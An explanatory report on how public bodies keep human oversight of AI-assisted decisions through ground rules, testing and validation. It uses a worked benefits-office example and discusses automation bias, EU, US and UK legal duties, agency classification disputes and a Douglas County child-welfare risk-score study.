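# How public organisations keep oversight of AI decisions through ground rules, experiments and validation

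## Why naming a human reviewer does not secure oversight

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to notice when an AI system is leading to a wrong decision and to correct that decision. Public bodies depend on it wherever AI systems score, sort, summarise or draft in cases about benefits, child protection, inspection or policing, and they usually assure the public that an official remains in charge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. Under its definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe, so appointing a reviewer is not enough on its own.

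An official in a benefits office might open a claim and see the number 82 beside it, in red. If the claim is sound and the number is misleading, the official can notice this only if they know what the 82 measures, such as the chance of fraud or of a missing document, and how often claims with that score turn out to have nothing wrong with them. They also need the file behind the score and enough time to read it. To act on what the file shows, they need a form or button that changes the outcome, some idea of what counts as a good reason to change it, and a manager who will not hold the change against them. Almost none of this comes with the job title, so someone more senior has to arrange it.

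### How AI enters a public decision

An output is whatever an AI system produces for a case. The 82 is a score, and other outputs include labels, summaries, draft letters and flags. A flag marks a case that has reached the threshold at which staff treat it differently. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes a typical score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool predicts the likelihood that a child will be removed from home within two years because of neglect or abuse. Child welfare workers see the prediction when they decide which reports to investigate.

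In New Zealand, the Ministry for Regulation's *AI Guidance* recommends AI mainly for lower-risk work, such as triaging applications, checking them for missing information and flagging inconsistencies for a person to look at. It says human judgement matters at every stage, but most at "points of consequence" like licensing and enforcement. The advice is sensible, but triage determines which cases anybody looks at, and officials may never see a case that isn't flagged. A decision point is any step where an output can change what the organisation does next, which includes scoring cases for triage as well as drafting a refusal.

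Summaries and drafts are harder to review than scores. An official can compare a wrong score with the file, but if a summary omits the claimant's stay in hospital, the official has nothing to disagree with unless they read the papers that the summary was supposed to save them from reading.

### Approving each case, watching a stream, reviewing in aggregate

People use phrases about a "loop" loosely when they describe the official's position. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these phrases by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision comes out until that person acts. With a human on the loop, decisions go through by default, and the person can stop or change them. Someone who reads last week's decisions in a log is also on the loop, but can influence only future cases unless the office holds the batch back until the reading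 is done. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add the phrase "human in command", which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains as people determining at a high level how the AI functions. In a public body, those people are the managers.

If the benefits office required approval of each case, an official would sign every suspension of payment. An official who receives 60 cases in a seven-hour working day has seven minutes for each, including the time to open the file. Under monitoring, suspensions would take effect automatically while an official watched the queue and halted any that looked wrong. This demands steady attention to a screen where little goes wrong. Under aggregate review, an analyst would look each month at suspensions by district or age group. That is too late for people whose payments have already stopped, but it may be the only way to see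 that the system flags valid claims in one district twice as often as in another. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for several layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system and the work around it perform over time, and compliance oversight that enforces legal and contractual obligations.

Baum and Laux conclude that an official who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without real judgement, is part of the process and does not oversee it. This conclusion is awkward for many public bodies. The statement "An official makes the final decision" means that a person must approve each case, but it doesn't establish whether that person examines it.

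### Automation bias

One reason an official may not be looking is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Green distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, so a benefits claim with something wrong becomes a missed case. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the official suspends a sound claim because of the 82 and so turns a false flag into a wrong decision.

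Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, and the bias persisted even after people were explicitly told to verify the system's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, interface and accountability. This variation is somewhat encouraging because managers can influence all three.

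### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches rest on the unchecked assumption that people can tell good outputs from bad ones and will override the bad ones. Most of the evidence Green reviews contradicts this. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions departed from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing.

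An override is an official's decision that departs from what the output or its governing rule suggests. Overrides can add more errors than they remove, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The official corrects 30 of the 100 but also overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 wrong decisions. The office ends up with 70 + 45 = 115 wrong decisions, where accepting every output would have left 100. To break even, the official would have to correct 45 of the 100 errors. If the vendor then halves the error rate, 50 outputs are wrong and 950 are right. Overriding 5% of the correct outputs now adds 47.5 wrong decisions on average, so the official must correct 95% of the errors to break even.

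The count treats all errors as equal. An office that worries more about wrongly stopping someone's rent money than about paying a bad claim would weigh them differently, and might still want the reviewer. But the count fits an observation that Green takes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation": organisations install a system because it does the job better than the staff, then ask the same staff to check it.

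Green's second charge, which follows from the first, is that if the human check does not work, requiring one makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame for errors from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff. Green's best example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a risk score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so, even if judges keep their discretion.

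The claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is probably too strong as a general rule. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) read the research as mixed in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An agency that relies on human oversight should still have to show that it works with its own system and staff.

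Green proposes "institutional oversight", which requires an agency to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it. The agency must show that the use crosses no "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights, that the decision does not need more individual discretion than an algorithm allows, and that the algorithm is trustworthy given the stakes. It must also provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, ideally from experiments with lay participants and then with practitioners, and a plan for monitoring those people afterwards. The public or an elected body then approves or rejects the proposal. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Green's proposal is stronger on whether to adopt a system than on how to run it day to day, which is most of a manager's work.

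### What the reviewer needs, and what offices wrongly assume

Sterz and colleagues offer the most usable account of what makes an individual overseer effective. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions, all of which a person must meet to do that.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing does not provide it. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and know which action would reduce it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

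The four conditions can conflict. Sterz and colleagues note that making officials accountable may sharpen their attention, but that an official who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand. Their account deliberately leaves open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because the answer depends on the setting. The first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so an official who lacks the power or the knowledge to stop a wrong decision is not, on this account, responsible for failing to stop it.

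In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, approached the same question through cases that had gone wrong. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) challenges twelve common assumptions. Two concern the technology: that a system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern people and systems together:

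- automation leaves human judgement untouched;
- a decision with a human supervisor is not automated;
- operators have the authority to override;
- they have workable means of doing so;
- people and machines combined do better;
- explanations improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a poor system.

The rest are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions.

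In Poland's public employment service, several conditions for effective oversight failed at once. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisors could officially override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claimants' reported income, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but many passed them on without proper review because management had set volume targets. The EDPS argues that these reviewers had the power and understanding they needed but lacked the right intentions, because their own organisation had distorted their intentions. Robodebt used simple data matching and did not need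 AI, but review would have failed in much the same way with a more sophisticated system.

High agreement between staff and system is harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This could reflect automation bias or a tool that is usually right. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and design its oversight accordingly. It also warns that trust in human checks can do harm, because organisations may test systems less thoroughly if they expect staff to catch errors. The paper uses cases selected to illustrate failure, so it cannot show how often oversight succeeds, but it does show that the causes of failure mostly lay above the reviewer's level.

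### Three arrangements that managers control

Managers can supply much of what the official with the 82 was missing through ground rules, experimentation, and validation backed by correction and review.

A ground rule is a shared written rule on what an output means and what staff may, must or must not do with it. For the benefits office it might read: "A score of 80 or more means that the income evidence needs a second look. It is not evidence of fraud. Do not suspend payment on the score alone." Rules also have to specify who acts. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives managers the task of making clear who can start what kind of intervention and under which conditions. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

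Experimentation covers testing, which checks the system's outputs before anyone uses them on real cases, and field trials, which compare decisions made with and without the system in real work. The alternative is a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of items it might contain: the overseer has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to overtrust, and has a stop button. An office could tick every item while its officials go on approving the system's incorrect flags, and only a trial would reveal the problem.

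Validation means checking an individual output or decision before it takes effect. Some errors will get through, so the office also needs correction (changing a wrong decision and repairing its effects) and review (re-examining decisions already made, on appeal or in samples).

Ground rules, experiments and validation do not work well alone. The ground rule's threshold of 80 is a guess until somebody has tested how many sound claims score above it and how many bad ones score below. A field trial needs a rule to test. If one team treats the score of 82 as a reason to phone the claimant and another treats it as grounds for suspension, the trial mixes two practices and nobody can tell which produced the result. Validation also needs a rule to check against. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observing a system's behaviour and outputs against relevant benchmarks. Without a benchmark, two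 checkers can read the same file, reach opposite conclusions and have no way to settle which is right.

The rules also depend on the checking. If checkers keep finding that claims scoring between 80 and 85 are sound, the office has reason to doubt the threshold, and a new threshold is again a guess until someone tests it.

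## Listing the decision points and the duties attached to them

The work starts with a list of decision points, because a manager can't write a ground rule for an output that nobody has noticed. Most offices know about the tool they bought and announced, but they tend to know less about outputs such as the label that moves an application into a slower queue or the summary that an appeals officer reads before opening the file. For each decision point, the manager records who decides, what else that person knows, what harm an error does, who may stop the system, and which legal duties apply.

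### The benefits office

The example from here on is an invented benefits office. It receives 20,000 applications a year, and 1,000 of them (5%) contain a serious error, meaning one large enough to change what the applicant should get. The error may favour the applicant, as with undeclared earnings, or disadvantage them, as with a disability supplement they forgot to claim. A tool scores every application from 1 to 20, with higher scores for applications more likely to contain a serious error. The threshold for flagging an application is 17. An official spends 15 minutes checking each flagged application before the office decides it, and the office decides the rest without that check. The tool flags 2,000 applications a year, of which 500 contain a serious error.

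| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (17 to 20) | 500 | 1,500 (false flags) | 2,000 |
| Not flagged (1 to 16) | 500 (missed cases) | 17,500 | 18,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

Three in four flags are false, and the tool misses half of the serious errors. It is still useful, because the 2,000 applications it flags contain about 500 serious errors, while 2,000 picked at random would contain only about 100. Checking the flagged applications takes 500 hours a year (2,000 × 15 minutes), while checking every application would take 5,000.

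The 500 missed cases never reach the official, so a list of decision points that starts with the official would leave out the step where those cases are missed.

### Tracing a case from arrival to appeal

Closed cases are a better starting point than the office's process diagram, which usually shows what the designers intended. The manager might take one application that the office paid without flagging, one that it flagged and found sound, one that it flagged and refused, and one that went to appeal. The manager then goes through each case with the staff who handled it and asks at each step whether a different output could have changed what happened to the applicant next. If so, the step is a decision point, even if nobody in the office calls it a decision.

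If the trace shows that the office also uses AI to check for missing documents, summarise evidence and draft letters, the list might look like this.

| Step | Output | What it can change | Who decides, and on what other information | Harm if it is wrong | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Label: "incomplete" | The system writes to the applicant and closes the application after 28 days without a reply | Nobody | A person who sent everything gets no benefit | Intake manager |
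| Scoring | Score from 1 to 20, flag at 17 | Whether anyone makes the 15-minute check | Nobody for the single case; the head of benefits set the threshold | Delay for 1,500 sound applications; 500 missed cases | Head of benefits |
| Check | Summary of the evidence | What the official looks for | The official, with the full file and a phone | A wrong refusal or a wrong award | Team leader |
| Decision letter | Draft with reasons | What the applicant can dispute | The official, with the award calculation | The applicant answers the wrong reason | Team leader |
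| Appeal | The earlier summary and score | How the appeals officer first sees the case | The appeals officer, with the file and the applicant's statement | The first error survives the appeal | Appeals manager |

The column on other information needs the most care. An official who has the file, a phone and 15 minutes may reach a view that depends little on the score. No official is in that position at the arrival and scoring steps, so the output determines what happens next. The statement that an official decides is true of this office, but it poorly describes two of the five rows.

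The harm column should cover errors in both directions, with numbers where the office has them. A false flag delays a sound application, and the applicant could miss a rent payment as a result. A missed case may lead to an overpayment that the office later tries to recover from someone who has spent it. Averaging the two into one "accuracy" figure would hide how the threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

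The entry "Who may stop it" needs to name a person and a deputy for holidays, and state clearly what they may stop. Any official can disregard a single summary, but switching off the scoring tool for the whole office requires separate authority, and whoever holds it must also know what staff will do the next morning. Going back to checking everything isn't a workable fallback, because fully replacing the flag would take 5,000 hours of checks.

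### Outputs that shape a decision without making it

Lawyers have begun to sort public uses of AI in a similar way. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) separates decision support, triage and full automation. These labels are useful, but a single tool can fit several of them. The office's score works as triage for the 18,000 applications that it does not flag, and as decision support for the official who sees a score of 19 beside an applicant's name.

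The broadest official account of what belongs on the list is the US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21 that governs how federal agencies use AI. It covers risks from AI whether the tool informs a decision or makes it, whether or not a person oversees it, and whether or not the people involved know how far the tool influenced them. It also covers decisions that nobody can readily see were made, as when a tool "silently declines to take an action", which is what happened in the benefits office's missed cases.

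Summaries raise a different problem, because an error in one can pass into the official's own reasons and then look like a human finding. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by lawyers and published by the campaign group Open Rights Group, finds that two tools in the UK asylum system lack adequate safeguards against inaccurate information becoming part of the decision-making process, and that nobody has adequately assessed how they affect the quality of decisions. A campaign group has an interest in that conclusion, but the risk is easy to check for. An appeal isn't a fresh look at the case if the appeals officer in the last row reads the same summary as the first official.

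### European Union: the duties exist, the dates have moved

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including tools that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The office's scoring tool very probably falls into this category. Article 6 lets a provider (the developer or supplier) argue that a listed tool poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. This exception doesn't apply if the tool profiles people, and it is hard to argue that scoring each applicant's likelihood of error is not profiling.

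Three articles matter most for oversight:

- **Article 14** binds the provider. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or override them, and stop the system.
- **Article 26** binds the deployer, here the benefits office. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.
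- **Article 27** requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment covers the process in which the office uses the tool, the people it affects, the likely harms, the oversight arrangements and what the office will do if the harms occur.

The division of duties between Articles 14 and 26 is sensible, but it can leave a gap in practice. A provider can supply an override button without knowing that each official has 60 cases a day. The deployer does know, and a regulator would presumably look to the words "authority" and "support" in Article 26. The assessment required by Article 27 resembles Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it, except that no elected body has to approve the assessment. Most of the decision-point table could go straight into it.

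None of the three articles applies to the benefits office yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which moved the start of these duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in service on that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An office that starts using a tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone therefore has two years and eight months longer to comply than one that starts a few weeks later, although applicants are exposed to the same errors at both offices.

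The amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged and lightened two related duties. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an Article 27 assessment may now refer to the office's data protection assessment where the two overlap, and the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template. The duty on staff AI literacy, which already applies, now requires organisations to support literacy but not to guarantee a particular level.

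One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. An office planning its oversight now has the Act's general wording but little settled detail on how to comply with it.

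### United States: the "principal basis" test

M-25-21 applies to federal agencies, not to county child welfare offices or state benefits offices. The memorandum calls a use of AI "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact if they serve as such a basis. For benefits, these include uses concerning people's ability to apply, decisions on requests, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. If an official concludes that a presumed use doesn't meet the definition, the official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification.

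For high-impact uses the memorandum sets seven minimum practices. The agency must:

- test the tool before deployment, by querying it from outside if the agency can't see the code or data;
- complete an impact assessment, with comments from an internal reviewer who took no part in the development and a signature from the person accepting the risk;
- monitor performance and harmful effects, including those that follow from a change in the tool or its setting;
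- train and assess the people who operate that particular tool;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document these practices, and had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not meet them. The chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or block critical operations. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

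The memorandum is more concrete than the EU text in places and, unlike the EU duties, is already in force. But it is an instruction from the White House budget office to other parts of government and creates no rights for the public, so an applicant can't rely on it in court as they might on a statute. Enforcement depends largely on the agencies' own reports and on outsiders reading them.

### United Kingdom: automated decisions and advised ones

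The UK GDPR sets specific rules for solely automated decisions, which Article 22A defines as those made without "meaningful" human involvement. An organisation judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that are significant and rely on sensitive data, such as health data. To make one, a public body would usually need either the person's explicit consent or both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest. Article 22D lets the government make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

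*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that the safeguards in Article 22C have applied since 5 February 2026 to significant decisions that use personal data and rest solely on automated processing. People must get information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The strictest UK duties may apply to the benefits office's most mundane tool, the document check. It closes an application after 28 days without anyone looking, and losing a claim is a significant effect by most readings. Having an official click "close" on each application without reading it wouldn't obviously change that, since the involvement has to be meaningful. The scoring tool probably avoids these duties for the flagged cases, because an official has 15 minutes to review each one.

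When an official actually makes the decision, with AI advice, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply, which can matter in litigation. Cornerstone Barristers' notes on *Hurfurt*, a 2026 information tribunal case involving the Department for Work and Pensions, record a strong public interest in disclosure and an inadequate privacy notice, but no fully automated decision.

Huq argues that an older duty, the *Tameside* duty to inquire, fills part of the gap. It comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about a minister's order that Tameside council go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. The minister doubted that the newly elected council could select pupils for the grammar schools in time, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But the minister hadn't established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without those teachers. Lord Diplock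 held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

Huq would extend the inquiry to the tool. If an AI output materially influences a decision, officials should know the facts of the case and also have reasonable grounds for thinking the system suitable and reliable. How much they must find out would depend on the statute and how heavily they rely on the output. On this view, an official in the benefits office who treats a score of 17 as strong evidence of error, without knowing that three in four flags are false, seems open to challenge.

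The argument is persuasive but isn't settled law, and the existing test is lenient. Under later case law, the decision about how far to inquire rests mainly with the authority, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. It isn't enough that further inquiry would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is adequate, because information about a tool's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once officials rely on the tool. Either way, an office that keeps its test results and gives them to the officials who use the scores is in a much better position than one that has only the vendor's brochure.

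### What happened after the US deadline

All three legal systems attach duties to a category, so an office can reduce its duties by changing the category. The US deadline of 3 April 2026 showed early on how this works in practice. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what the outlet learned when it asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to comply.

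Some agencies had made substantial progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor reported pausing or stopping any use that fell short. Other agencies' assurances didn't quite match their published inventories. A NASA spokesperson said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the inventory listed monitoring protocols as still in progress and showed no completed independent review. There was no information about an appeal process for the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use hadn't met all the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor posted an update.

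Agencies removed other tools from the high-impact category altogether. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, and the Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Those changes may well be right, since a general office assistant seems unlikely to be the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But outsiders can't tell a correct reclassification from a convenient one unless the agency gives its reasons. FedScoop also relied on inventories and press offices, so a completed field shows that an agency entered something there, but not that the practice works.

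### The Homeland Security dispute

The sharpest disagreement concerns the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its January 2026 inventory classed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes it as extracting addresses from records such as warrants to give officers higher-quality leads. DHS says it chose this classification because the outputs are only standardised address data and "do not serve as a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects.

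In the critical opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that DHS's real defence is that a human always reviews the output before acting. Froude calls this a fallacy, since people can't review an output without being influenced by it. Froude's best example is a surveillance tower that detects movement near the border, identifies whether it is a person and alerts agents. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because it "merely alerts" them. But agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alert determines where they go.

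Froude overstates the case. DHS does classify some enforcement tools as high-impact, including Mobile Fortify, a face and fingerprint matching app. And the reasons DHS gives for ELITE and the tower concern what the outputs do and don't mention human review. If the department did rely on review alone, that would conflict with M-25-21, under which a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". A footnote to the same passage offers DHS a better argument. A tool can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output doesn't actually serve as a principal basis for the decision.

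The dispute is over how much weight "a principal basis" requires. Just Security, commenting on the Biden administration's earlier memorandum, which used the same phrase, argued that the output must be an important factor but not necessarily the predominant one. That seems the better reading, given the word "a", and under it the tower belongs in the class. ELITE is harder to classify. Copying an address from a warrant is clerical work, but a wrong address can send armed officers to the wrong home, so much depends on whether anyone checks the address against the original record before they leave.

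The department's next inventory came months late and did little to help outsiders judge. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had previously filled in. ICE moved a licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and also removed its safeguard fields. A translation tool for immigration interviews turned out to have been running since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised a screening tool to high-impact. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that any downgrade should come with at least a written justification.

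The benefits office could face the same argument about its own flag. A manager might say that the score isn't a principal basis for anything because an official checks every flagged application. That is arguable for the 2,000 flagged cases, depending on what the official does with the 15 minutes. The argument fails for the other 18,000, because the score is the only reason nobody checked them. The office should therefore classify each row of its list separately, write down the reason and the date, and keep the record of safeguards even when it puts a tool in a lower class.

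## Writing shared rules for what an AI output means

Each output on the list of decision points needs a ground rule. In the benefits office, the head of benefits presumably knows why the threshold is 17. The official who opens a flagged application sees only the number, and one official may read an 18 as "probably dishonest" while a colleague at the next desk reads it as "probably a missing payslip". A usable rule settles:

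- what the output predicts, and what staff might wrongly take it to predict;
- how often it is right at each level;
- what information it leaves out;
- what action it permits;
- when an official should override it;
- what reason the official records;
- whom to ask when the rule doesn't fit.

A county in Colorado gave its staff a carefully built score and some training but answered few of these questions for them. It let researchers film what happened next.

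### What staff did with a score in Douglas County

Child welfare staff in Douglas County meet in small teams to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. They assign each report (a "referral") to a caseworker or screen it out, which means the county takes no further action. The county introduced a tool that scores each child's risk of being removed from home within 24 months on a scale of 1 to 20. In a randomised trial, only some teams could see the score. Seeing it had a modest effect on decisions, and recordings of the meetings suggest why.

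In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 referrals. Every team member had taken a mandatory three-hour course, where they were taught that the score was based on past child welfare and benefits records, did not take the current report into account and did not require any particular action. Teams read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed the case. Those with access opened the score only after this discussion, and were to factor it into their final decision. A referral took about 12 minutes on average, though some took one minute and others 40.

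When the score supported the team's decision, someone would say it "makes sense" and the team would move on. The researchers never saw staff question such a score. Middle scores frustrated staff. After a long discussion of one difficult referral, a team opened the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called middle scores "useless". The screen also showed what percentage of children at each score would probably be placed outside the home, but staff discussed only the score. A team could have used those percentages to agree on a level of risk above which it would normally investigate, but the researchers saw no team do this.

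When a score contradicted their view, staff usually explained it away. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to history or to factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past". Another screened out a neglect report, also with a score of 19, because the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school.

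A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a team had screened out a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's lacerations, and the team reconsidered. In the other, a team had screened out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation. Across the referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between score and decision.

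The transcripts can't show which decisions were right, and a team that judges well without a score would also rarely change its mind after seeing one. They come from one county soon after the tool's launch, staff knew researchers were watching, and the county has since updated the tool. Still, some of the confusion was avoidable. Several staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool didn't use that information. Some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. One caseworker could explain a high score only by saying "there's a lot of risk factors".

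### Turning the scale into plain rules

At the time of the study, children scoring below 9 had a less than 5% chance of being placed outside the home within 24 months, while those scoring 20 had a 35% chance. A county could turn that scale into rules like these, which use Douglas County's percentages and illustrative actions.

| Score | What it means | What it does not mean | What the team does |
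|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Of 100 children with scores in this range, fewer than 5 go into care within two years | That today's report is minor or untrue | Decides on the report; never cites a low score as a reason to disregard an injury |
| 9 to 19 | The risk lies between the other two rows; the screen gives the percentage for each score | That the child is "halfway" to danger | Reads out the percentage instead of the score, then decides on the report |
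| 20 | Of 100 such children, about 35 go into care within two years and 65 do not | That someone has abused the child | Asks a supervisor to read the file before screening out |

The scale divides children into 20 ranked bands, so a score of 12 is a little above the middle of the ranking, not a 50% chance of placement. The predicted risks differed only moderately in the middle of the scale, so the risk at 12 is probably much closer to 5% than to 35%. Staff who found the middle scores uninformative were partly right, but they could have learned this once from a rule instead of rediscovering it at each meeting.

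The rule should also name the predicted event precisely. Removal from home is an action by agencies and courts, and it is not the same as abuse. A high score therefore does not directly measure whether the current allegation is true.

A fact that the tool could not have used is a good reason for departing from a score, as in "The child has a fresh injury, and the score leaves out today's report." "The score gives too much weight to history" is a weaker reason, because it is a theory about the model that no team can test on one family. A ground rule can direct the first kind of reason to the case record and the second to whoever maintains the tool.

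### Ostrom's rules as a checklist

Even when a written rule is clear, office habits also shape what staff do. The political economist Elinor Ostrom called the dos and don'ts a group actually follows, written or not, its "rules in use", and sorted them into seven kinds. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) apply these to clinical teams in England and Wales and ask what AI might change. They work mainly from existing literature, so their account is more useful as a checklist than as evidence.

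| Kind of rule | In a clinical team | Question for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Position: which roles exist | Trainees and consultants have different tasks and powers | Who owns the threshold, and who explains the score? |
| Boundary: who may enter or leave a role | Doctors need a licence and continuing training | What must an official know before checking flagged applications? |
| Aggregation: how several views become one decision | Specialists confer, and each patient has a named consultant | Who decides when two officials read a flagged file differently? |
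| Information: who knows what | Seniors question juniors about their reasoning | Do officials see how often each score is right? |
| Payoff: what people gain or lose | A trainee's progress depends partly on seniors' opinions | Does clearing a flag cost an official time or standing? |
| Scope: which outcomes are possible | National guidance shapes the range of treatments | Can a flag lead to a refusal, or only to a question? |
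| Choice: what a person in a role may do | A junior's freedom to act depends on a senior's trust | May an official clear a flag without approval? |

The payoff row is easy to neglect because nobody writes in a procedure that disagreeing with the tool will annoy a manager. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score", although staff had learned in training that the score didn't require them to do anything. Poland's employment service had a similar unwritten rule against overrides. Managers can find out the payoff rule by asking staff what happened to the last person who disagreed with the tool.

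AI can also weaken the boundary rule over time. Morgan and colleagues warn that trainees may later be less able to oversee a system if it takes over the tasks they used to learn from. For example, a new benefits official who checks only flagged applications may never learn what an ordinary, sound application looks like, so training should include some unflagged files.

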